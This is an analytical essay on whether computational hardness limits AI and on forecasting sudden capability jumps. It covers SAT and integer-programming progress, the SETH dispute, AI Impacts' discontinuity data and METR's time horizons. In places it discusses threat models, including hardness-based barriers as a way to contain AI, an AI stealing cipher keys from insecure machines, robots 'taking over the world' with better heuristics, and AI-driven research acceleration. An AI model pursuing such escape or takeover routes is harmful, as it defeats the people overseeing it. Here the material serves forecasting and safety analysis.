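The claim that most tasks are hard leaves out the usual ways round a hardness result, such as settling for a near-best answer. Gwern adds some that the eight cases don't illustrate. A randomised algorithm may give a wrong answer, but running it several times can make an error less likely than a hardware fault. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern ranks the possibility that P = NP, or that quantum computers will help, as the least important in practice, which fits the cases, since none needed either.

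The cases contradict the claim that hard problems are solvable only at small sizes. According to Vardi, SAT solvers were routinely handling formulas with more than a million variables by 2010. Gwern cites a solver that settled an airport-planning instance with 1.46 million variables and 141.5 million clauses.

Gwern's answer on how far ahead the best agent can get is weaker. He points out that better code, special chips and more machines can make one agent thousands or millions of times faster than another. A million-fold speedup lets a method that takes n² steps handle inputs a thousand times larger, but lets one that takes 2ⁿ steps handle only about 20 more items. So for agents that differ only in speed, the premise is roughly right about exponential methods.

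The argument fails when agents use different methods. Running the 2001 integer-programming solvers for twelve times as long achieved far less than replacing them with the 2020 solvers.

Gwern's reply about rewards is that a small edge can decide a contest and edges accumulate. He estimates that the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. Treating that as the chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The television auction is an even better example, since in simulations a solver that handled about one more problem in every 730 cut the cost by almost $1 billion.

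The cases can't test the premise that many AIs together would matter little. Gwern replies that software can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Even a population of copied human minds, with algorithms no better than people's, would change society a great deal.

### Hard problems as a fence

Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research lab, takes the opposite view in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025). He argues that claims about superintelligence come down to intuition because nobody has a definition of intelligence that supports theorems. Hardness has such a definition, and it applies to every program, however clever. He expects hardness to constrain AI. Engineers could build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and AI systems would run into naturally hard problems, as people do. He concludes that fears of AI ending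 human life are too vague to justify extreme measures such as halting research.

His examples of natural barriers are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag). Software solves large real-world instances of all three, so they make poor barriers.

NP-hardness is not enough to build a cryptographic barrier. Cryptographers need a way to generate instances that are nearly all hard, whereas an NP-hardness proof only implies that some hard instances exist. They therefore choose particular problems that experts have tried to break for decades without success.

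Even a sound cipher doesn't stop an attacker who can get around it. Gwern notes that, according to the leaked Snowden files, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped cables between data centres and got weaknesses into commercial software. An AI that can't break a cipher might similarly steal the key, but only if it can reach the machine that holds it. Adams is right that ciphers can limit an AI, but they only stop it from reading certain messages, and that protection depends on people keeping their computers secure.

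At the other extreme, *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. One commenter concedes that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would matter much.

The post goes too far, because complexity theory gives better evidence that tasks are easy than that they are hard. A method that sorts n items in about n log₂ n comparisons does so for every list, so sorting a billion items takes about 30 billion comparisons. A hardness proof gives no such assurance about a particular instance, but it is still some evidence. Someone who knows only that a task is NP-hard should expect an exact method to become impractically slow as instances grow.

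Some natural tasks are hard in practice as well as in theory. Probably no computer will ever be able to judge who would win from a randomly chosen Go position with perfect play on both sides. Chaotic systems are also hard to predict, though they are limited more by measurement than by computation. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, extending the useful forecast by ten days requires measurements 32 times as accurate, and extending it by thirty days requires measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

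Gwern answers instability with a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A builder who puts a roof over a stadium no longer has to worry about rain. But control works only where the agent can change things, and it doesn't help with playing Go perfectly.

An AI doesn't need to play perfect Go to beat people, who can't play it perfectly either. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, makes the same point about robots taking over the world. They wouldn't need to solve NP problems in polynomial time, only to have better imperfect heuristics than ours. A task that is hard for everyone leaves an AI with no advantage over people only if partial progress on it is worthless, as it is in breaking a cipher.

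### How far to trust a hardness assumption

Most hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions, and in 2016 Vardi and Fortnow disagreed in public about how much confidence those assumptions deserve. The dispute was partly about edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string of letters into another. For two strings of n letters, the standard method takes about n² steps, which is a trillion when n is a million. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had proved that if SETH, the strong version of ETH, is true, no method can lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. A news outlet ran a headline saying that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist.

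In *The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions*, an editorial in Communications of the ACM, Vardi warned that theorists who get used to one assumption find it easier to accept a stronger one. He objected that the only evidence for SETH was that nobody had found a much faster algorithm for SAT. He said most progress in the previous 40 years had come from clever new algorithms, and he would bet on more of those rather than on new proofs of hardness.

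Fortnow replied on the Computational Complexity blog that researchers had no tools for proving strong limits without assumptions. He agreed that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, so it still pointed to extremely hard problems.

In *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses*, a blog post written with Ken Regan, Lipton (2016) sided with Vardi and gave SETH even odds of being true. They contrasted it with general relativity, which had predicted unusual effects that physicists later confirmed. A commenter replied that one such prediction had followed from SETH, about how much three parties must communicate to compare their data, and that others had since proved this prediction without assuming SETH.

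AI systems refuted SETH in October 2026, so Vardi would have won his bet. The confirmed prediction is still true, but its confirmation was weak evidence for SETH, since a false assumption can have true consequences. Fortnow's forecast about the near future held for more than ten years. He points out on the Computational Complexity blog that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still hold, so computing edit distance may need about n² steps after all.

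The dispute mattered little for the strings that people usually compare, which tend to be similar. If two strings of length n differ in only d places, known methods need roughly n × d steps. For strings of a million letters with a hundred differences, that is a hundred million steps instead of a trillion.

Worst-case guarantees and practical performance also differ for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. In 2015 László Babai found an algorithm with a far better worst-case guarantee than any before it. But according to Lipton, Babai said that it can't compete with existing software, which almost always solves the problem very quickly.

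The 2026 refutation weakens one kind of argument about AI. The case for SETH was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Such failures are weaker evidence now that AI systems have joined the search. Brunner and colleagues discuss what to assume if their replacement for ETH fails too. Fast algorithms for all of NP would need a far larger improvement than OpenAI's, so the refutation gives little reason to expect P = NP.

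### Which limits survive

If P ≠ NP, no AI will have a fast method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but this matters very little for most uses. The claim that AI can't solve the instances people want holds in narrower circumstances, such as when an opponent designs the instances and a near-miss is worthless, or when the user insists on a proof and the available bounds are weak, as in quadratic assignment. Apart from ciphers, the cases offer almost no evidence that AI can't do better than people.

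Air France's crew schedules are provably optimal for the model that the researchers solved, so no AI can find a cheaper schedule for the same flights under the same rules. Further savings have to come from changing the model, for example by planning aircraft and crews together, or from rebuilding the schedule faster after a storm.

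## Forecasting sudden gains

Well-designed ciphers have resisted attack for decades, while predictions of the hardest protein structures went from poor to nearly laboratory quality in four years. Forecasters want to tell such tasks apart beforehand and, if possible, predict when a gain will come. Hardness proofs don't indicate the timing. Past rates of progress help more, but they can also mislead, because steady progress often looks sudden to people waiting for it.

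### What a speed-up buys

Suppose a method takes c·bⁿ seconds on an instance of size n, where c and b are constants, and the user can wait L seconds. The largest solvable instance is the one for which c·bⁿ = L, so

n = log(L/c) / log b

If the software becomes s times faster, c falls to c/s and the solvable size grows by

log s / log b

The table shows what a thousandfold speed-up adds, which is about what integer-programming software and computers together gained between 2001 and 2020.

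| b | Extra time for each added unit of size | Units added by a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10% | 72 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 694 |
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 6,911 |

All four methods are exponential, so worst-case theory puts them in the same class. But the speed-up makes almost no difference to a user whose instances behave like the first row and a large difference to one whose instances behave like the last. Timing current software gives b for the instances people need, which a proof of NP-hardness doesn't. If an airline's solver takes one minute for 500 flights and 2.7 minutes for 600, b is the hundredth root of 2.7, or about 1.01.

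A better method can also lower b, which multiplies the solvable size instead of adding to it. If c is a millionth of a second, the largest instance solvable in an hour has 31 units at b = 2 and 2,211 at b = 1.01. Clause learning in SAT solvers did this on some formulas by making the proofs exponentially shorter. So a forecaster who hears that an AI system has sped up a solver should ask whether the speedup stays constant or grows with instance size.

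### Deadlines turn steady progress into jumps

Suppose a planner has one hour to solve a model that now takes 1,000 hours, and improvements in software and hardware together double the solving speed every year. After nine years the model still takes about two hours, so the planner still can't solve it in time. After ten years it takes 59 minutes, and the planner can routinely solve a problem that was out of reach for a decade.

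When a planner has many instances to solve, how sudden progress looks depends on how widely their running times vary. Suppose the slowest of 100 instances takes four times as long as the fastest. If the solver's speed doubles every year, it takes two years to go from finishing none of them on time to finishing all of them. If the slowest takes a million times as long, the same change takes twenty years. Someone counting solved instances would see a breakthrough in the first case and slow progress in the second, although the solver improved at the same rate in both.

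In tests by Koch and colleagues, old solvers could not finish 149 integer programs in 24 hours, while new ones finished them in 104 seconds on average. That is an 830-fold speed-up, which a steady doubling every two years would produce in two decades. The real speed-up was larger by an unknown amount, because nobody ran the old solvers to the end. We also can't tell from the count of newly solved instances whether the gain came steadily or in jumps.

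*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, describes the same effect outside computing. Aeroplanes flew faster and further year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. With enough range, the Wright brothers' first plane, which had a top speed of 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

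Missiles are an even clearer example. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the separate trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. The lesson is to follow the quantity that is improving, such as running time or range, as well as the reported record.

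### How often trends jump

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 150 at once, that would be a 150-year discontinuity. The group looked at 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives, book prices and chess programs.

Ten events each produced more than a century of progress in at least one trend and were clearly outside any plausible extrapolation. Five more produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps, which together made up 14% of all progress. The large jumps occurred only about once per trend per thousand years.

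Even these figures probably overstate how common large jumps are, since the group chose many trends because somebody had suggested they contained one. Grace treats the one-third share as an upper limit for an ordinary trend. The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst fits to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. The sizes of naval ships fitted an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead.

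Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the example closest to a hardness proof. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature, surprisingly in a ceramic, and the following year another material passed 90 kelvin. The limit had seemed to apply to every material, much as a lower bound on one proof method can seem to apply to every SAT solver.

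Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

The study included only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition. The group wrote this up in April 2020, months before AlphaFold 2's result. The project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), was last updated in March 2021.

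### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined software gains in SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, integer programming and some kinds of machine learning. Better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and the gains were fairly smooth on a scale of years. The study predates AlphaGo and nearly everything that people now call AI.

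Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, tried to avoid picking famous successes by including every problem discussed in 57 textbooks. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, whose improvements they traced through more than 1,137 papers. They counted an improvement if it lowered the worst-case running time of an exact method. For example, moving from n² steps to n log₂ n makes a method about 50,000 times faster at n = 1 million.

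| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half the algorithm families hardly improved. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced an exponential-time method with a polynomial-time one. Hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms had "large, but infrequent" gains. The average family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm.

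The two studies measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict Grace's smooth curves. Every new worst-case bound is a sudden improvement, while performance on test problems also reflects hundreds of small changes, which average out into a smooth trend.

For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that Sherry and Thompson's measure misses most of the progress in the cases here. Cutting planes, column generation and clause learning did not lower the worst-case bounds for the problems they made solvable, and the study leaves out heuristics altogether. The measure can also overstate progress. Because it ignores constants, it would record a 2^30,000-fold improvement at a million variables for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which is no faster than exhaustive search at any size a computer could hold. Sherry and Thompson found that ignoring constants made almost no difference for the 65%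 of families they could check. They named fast matrix multiplication as an exception, and the 2026 algorithms are more extreme exceptions.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better training methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. By comparison, the 50-fold gain in integer-programming algorithms over two decades equals one doubling every three and a half years.

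The eight-month figure can't show whether progress came in jumps, because the researchers fitted a curve that assumes a constant rate. It also covers only a model's initial training, not later steps such as training it to reason or letting it use tools. Growth in the amount of computing developers used contributed even more to progress than better algorithms did.

Much of the recent progress has come from those later steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields with little computation, and developers had targeted both. A measure they had not targeted showed no clear acceleration, although it had too little early data to rule one out.

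### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours or can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

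In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at about 3.6 months, or growth of ten times a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

This trend supports a rough forecast. A working month is about 173 hours, or 2.7 doublings above 27 hours. AI systems would succeed at half of month-long tasks after about ten months at the recent rate, or about seventeen at the slower rate. But the forecast covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and several findings affect how much to trust it.

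The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

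Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily for longer ones. Measured in human time, an AI system that improved at a constant rate would therefore appear to progress quickly through that range and more slowly after it. Part of any apparent sudden gain may come from this unevenness in the measure.

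The largest discrepancy is between METR's chart and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), whose complexity argument Gwern disputes, compares extrapolations of the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If a factor of 33 stayed constant, ordinary work would lag the chart by five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. METR itself had found that AI systems do worse on messy tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

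The November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A separate METR report, summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research on AI. The acceleration is a change of slope, and it might never appear as a jump on a chart of any one skill.

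### How forecasts have fared

Some people had made specific forecasts about METR's trend. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) recalled arguments he had found fairly compelling for very fast progress that year. Those arguments might have implied that METR's time horizon would reach eight hours by August. It was a little over two hours, and even much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

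The following year the worry was instead that forecasts were too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best measured model was then at about five hours. By 5 March a new model had reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Public models were at up to 27 hours in November, so her January median looks fairly good, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

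Another post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, forecast that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending much of their computing on the new training methods. The pace had not dropped back as of November.

Mathematicians and theorists did worse at forecasting AI's progress on proofs. Finding proofs is directly connected to the hardness results, since a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would also find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is reasonably short. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, Fortnow argued that computing was heading for "Optiland", a world in which people solve many of the hardest NP-complete problems in practice while ciphers remain secure. That forecast has held up well. But he also wrote in 2022 that the field was a long way from his dream of an AI system that could take one of his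 papers, fill in the details of the proofs and verify them. In November 2026 he admitted on the Computational Complexity blog that he had "failed to imagine" AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with alone.

His co-blogger, Gasarch, described two possible futures after an OpenAI system settled a question of Paul Erdős's about distances between points in May 2026. In one of them such results would be rare, because the May result was a counterexample to an interesting question and needed only known mathematics, a combination that might not recur for a while. OpenAI then solved ten open problems in August. On 1 September Gasarch told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven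 famous questions with a million-dollar prize, and both men thought that might take a while. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, concedes that the "rare occurrence" future "did not age well" and rebuts his own reasons for it. Disproving a general conjecture can need an infinite family of counterexamples, which is close to proving a general theorem. He also suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, in which case being limited to it was never much of a restriction.

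Gasarch's mistake resembles the planner's in the deadline example. An open problem is either solved or not, so if an AI system improved at mathematics for ten years before solving one, a record of solved problems would show no progress in that time. When the first solution arrived, he looked for what was special about that problem, but the better guess was that many others were only slightly harder.

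These forecasts erred in both directions, and there are too few of them to estimate an error rate. Gasarch gave no probabilities for his two scenarios, so nobody can score them properly. Greenblatt's and Cotra's mistakes are more useful because they gave numbers.

### Questions to ask beforehand

The conditions that recur in the successful cases can be turned into questions that a forecaster could answer before knowing the outcome:

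- Does the hardness result concern the instances people want, or only ones built to be hard?
- How far are present methods from what users need, and from the best possible answer?
- Can a computer check an answer cheaply?
- Is there published theory that nobody has built into working software?
- Will an opponent change the instances in response?

A method that is only slightly too slow to be practical will soon look like a breakthrough, and timing it on instances of increasing size gives a rough idea of when. The gap between current solutions and the best possible ones limits how much better they can get, and for Air France's crew schedules that gap is already zero.

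Easy checking helps because a search program can discard bad answers and a developer can train a model by rewarding right ones. The results from METR and Epoch AI fit this, but people also measure progress most easily where answers are easy to check, so they could be missing gains elsewhere.

Here is how the questions might have come out for some of the cases, using what people knew at the time.

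| Task and date | Are the wanted instances known to be hard? | Distance from the goal | Cheap check | Unused theory | Opponent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programs, 1997 | Unknown | Large on many real models | Yes | Thirty years of it | No | Tenfold speed-up in 1998 |
| SAT for chip checking, 1995 | Unknown | Large | Yes | Some | No | Up to a hundred times faster by the early 2000s |
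| Go, December 2014 | No | A few stones | Yes | Yes, networks that predict moves | People only | Beat a top player in 2016 |
| Hardest proteins, 2016 | No | Score of 40, against a target of 90 | Yes, against measured structures | Some | No | Score of 87 in 2020 |
| Card fraud, 2020 | No hardness result | Unknown | Weeks late | Some | Yes | Slow gains, and a shift to scams |
| Long tours, 2025 | No | Well under 1% | Yes | Little | No | AI agents gained no more than a changed setting would |
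| Breaking a good cipher | Yes, by design | Enormous | Yes | None known | Yes, the designer | No break |
| Open mathematical problems, May 2026 | No | One notable success | Yes, with proof-checking software | Plenty | No | Ten problems in August, then Navier-Stokes |

The questions are most useful for identifying problems where large gains are unlikely. Ciphers fail on several counts, long tours have almost no room left for improvement, and fraud involves an opponent and slow feedback. The questions are less useful for predicting the size of a gain, and no row gives a date. The protein row gives no reason to predict a score of 87 instead of 60, and SAT, with only some unused theory, improved about as much as integer programming, which had thirty years of it.

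Most of the questions would have encouraging answers for quadratic assignment, the hospital-layout problem, although proofs of optimality have come very slowly. This delay matters only to someone who needs a proof, so the forecaster has to define "solved" before answering the questions.

### The hindsight problem and a fair test

All of these answers come from people who already know the outcome, and hindsight affects "unused theory" the most. In 1997 the literature on integer programming contained hundreds of ideas, but only the 1998 release showed how well they worked together. A forecaster at the time would also have found unused theory in fields where nothing followed. The choice of cases depends on hindsight too. AI Impacts says of Grace's 2013 report that integer programming came to people's attention because it had already improved, and that other optimisation problems had less consistent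 gains.

Almost any five plausible questions would have fitted the table's eight rows, so only forecasts made in advance can show whether these questions are any good.

Very large jumps are too rare for such a test. Jumps equal to a century of progress at the previous rate occur once per trend per thousand years, so a researcher who followed 100 trends for a decade would expect to see only one. The test needs frequent events, such as new solutions to problems in MIPLIB, the public library of integer programs. MIPLIB had more than 300 unsolved instances in 2018 and has a little over 200 now, so about 5% of the remaining instances are solved each year. At that rate, roughly 30 more will be solved in the next three years.

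The researcher would draw tasks from several such lists, because the instances in MIPLIB get much the same answers to most of the questions. The tasks could include vehicle routing instances that still lack proofs, open mathematical problems, and some tasks with no easy way to check the answer, such as rebuilding an airline's schedule after a storm. Choosing at random from each list would stop anyone from picking the fields that already look exciting. Two people would then answer the five questions separately for every task. If they often disagreed, the questions would be too vague to use.

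For each task, the forecaster would publish a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. The usual score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast would score 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't, so lower is better. If 14% of the MIPLIB instances are solved within three years, giving every instance a 14% chance would score about 0.12 on average. The five questions are worth asking only if they lead to forecasts that beat both this score and a simple extrapolation of each task's past trend. The 14% rate may turn out wrong if AI systems speed up the whole field, so the researcher should score forecasts of how many instances are solved separately from forecasts of which ones.

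In October 2026, Nvidia's graphics-processor solver, cuOpt, proved optimal answers for only 86 of GAMS's 233 test instances within a ten-minute limit, while three commercial solvers together proved 212. The instances that only the commercial solvers proved are clearly solvable, a computer can check the results, no opponent is involved, and decades of published work on cuts and branching may not yet be running on graphics processors. The questions therefore point to a large rise in the number of cuOpt's proofs within a few years. The main reason for doubt is that tree search runs poorly on graphics processors. If cuOpt still proves fewer than 120 of the 233 under the same time limit at the end of 2028, that would be evidence against using the questions to forecast sudden gains.
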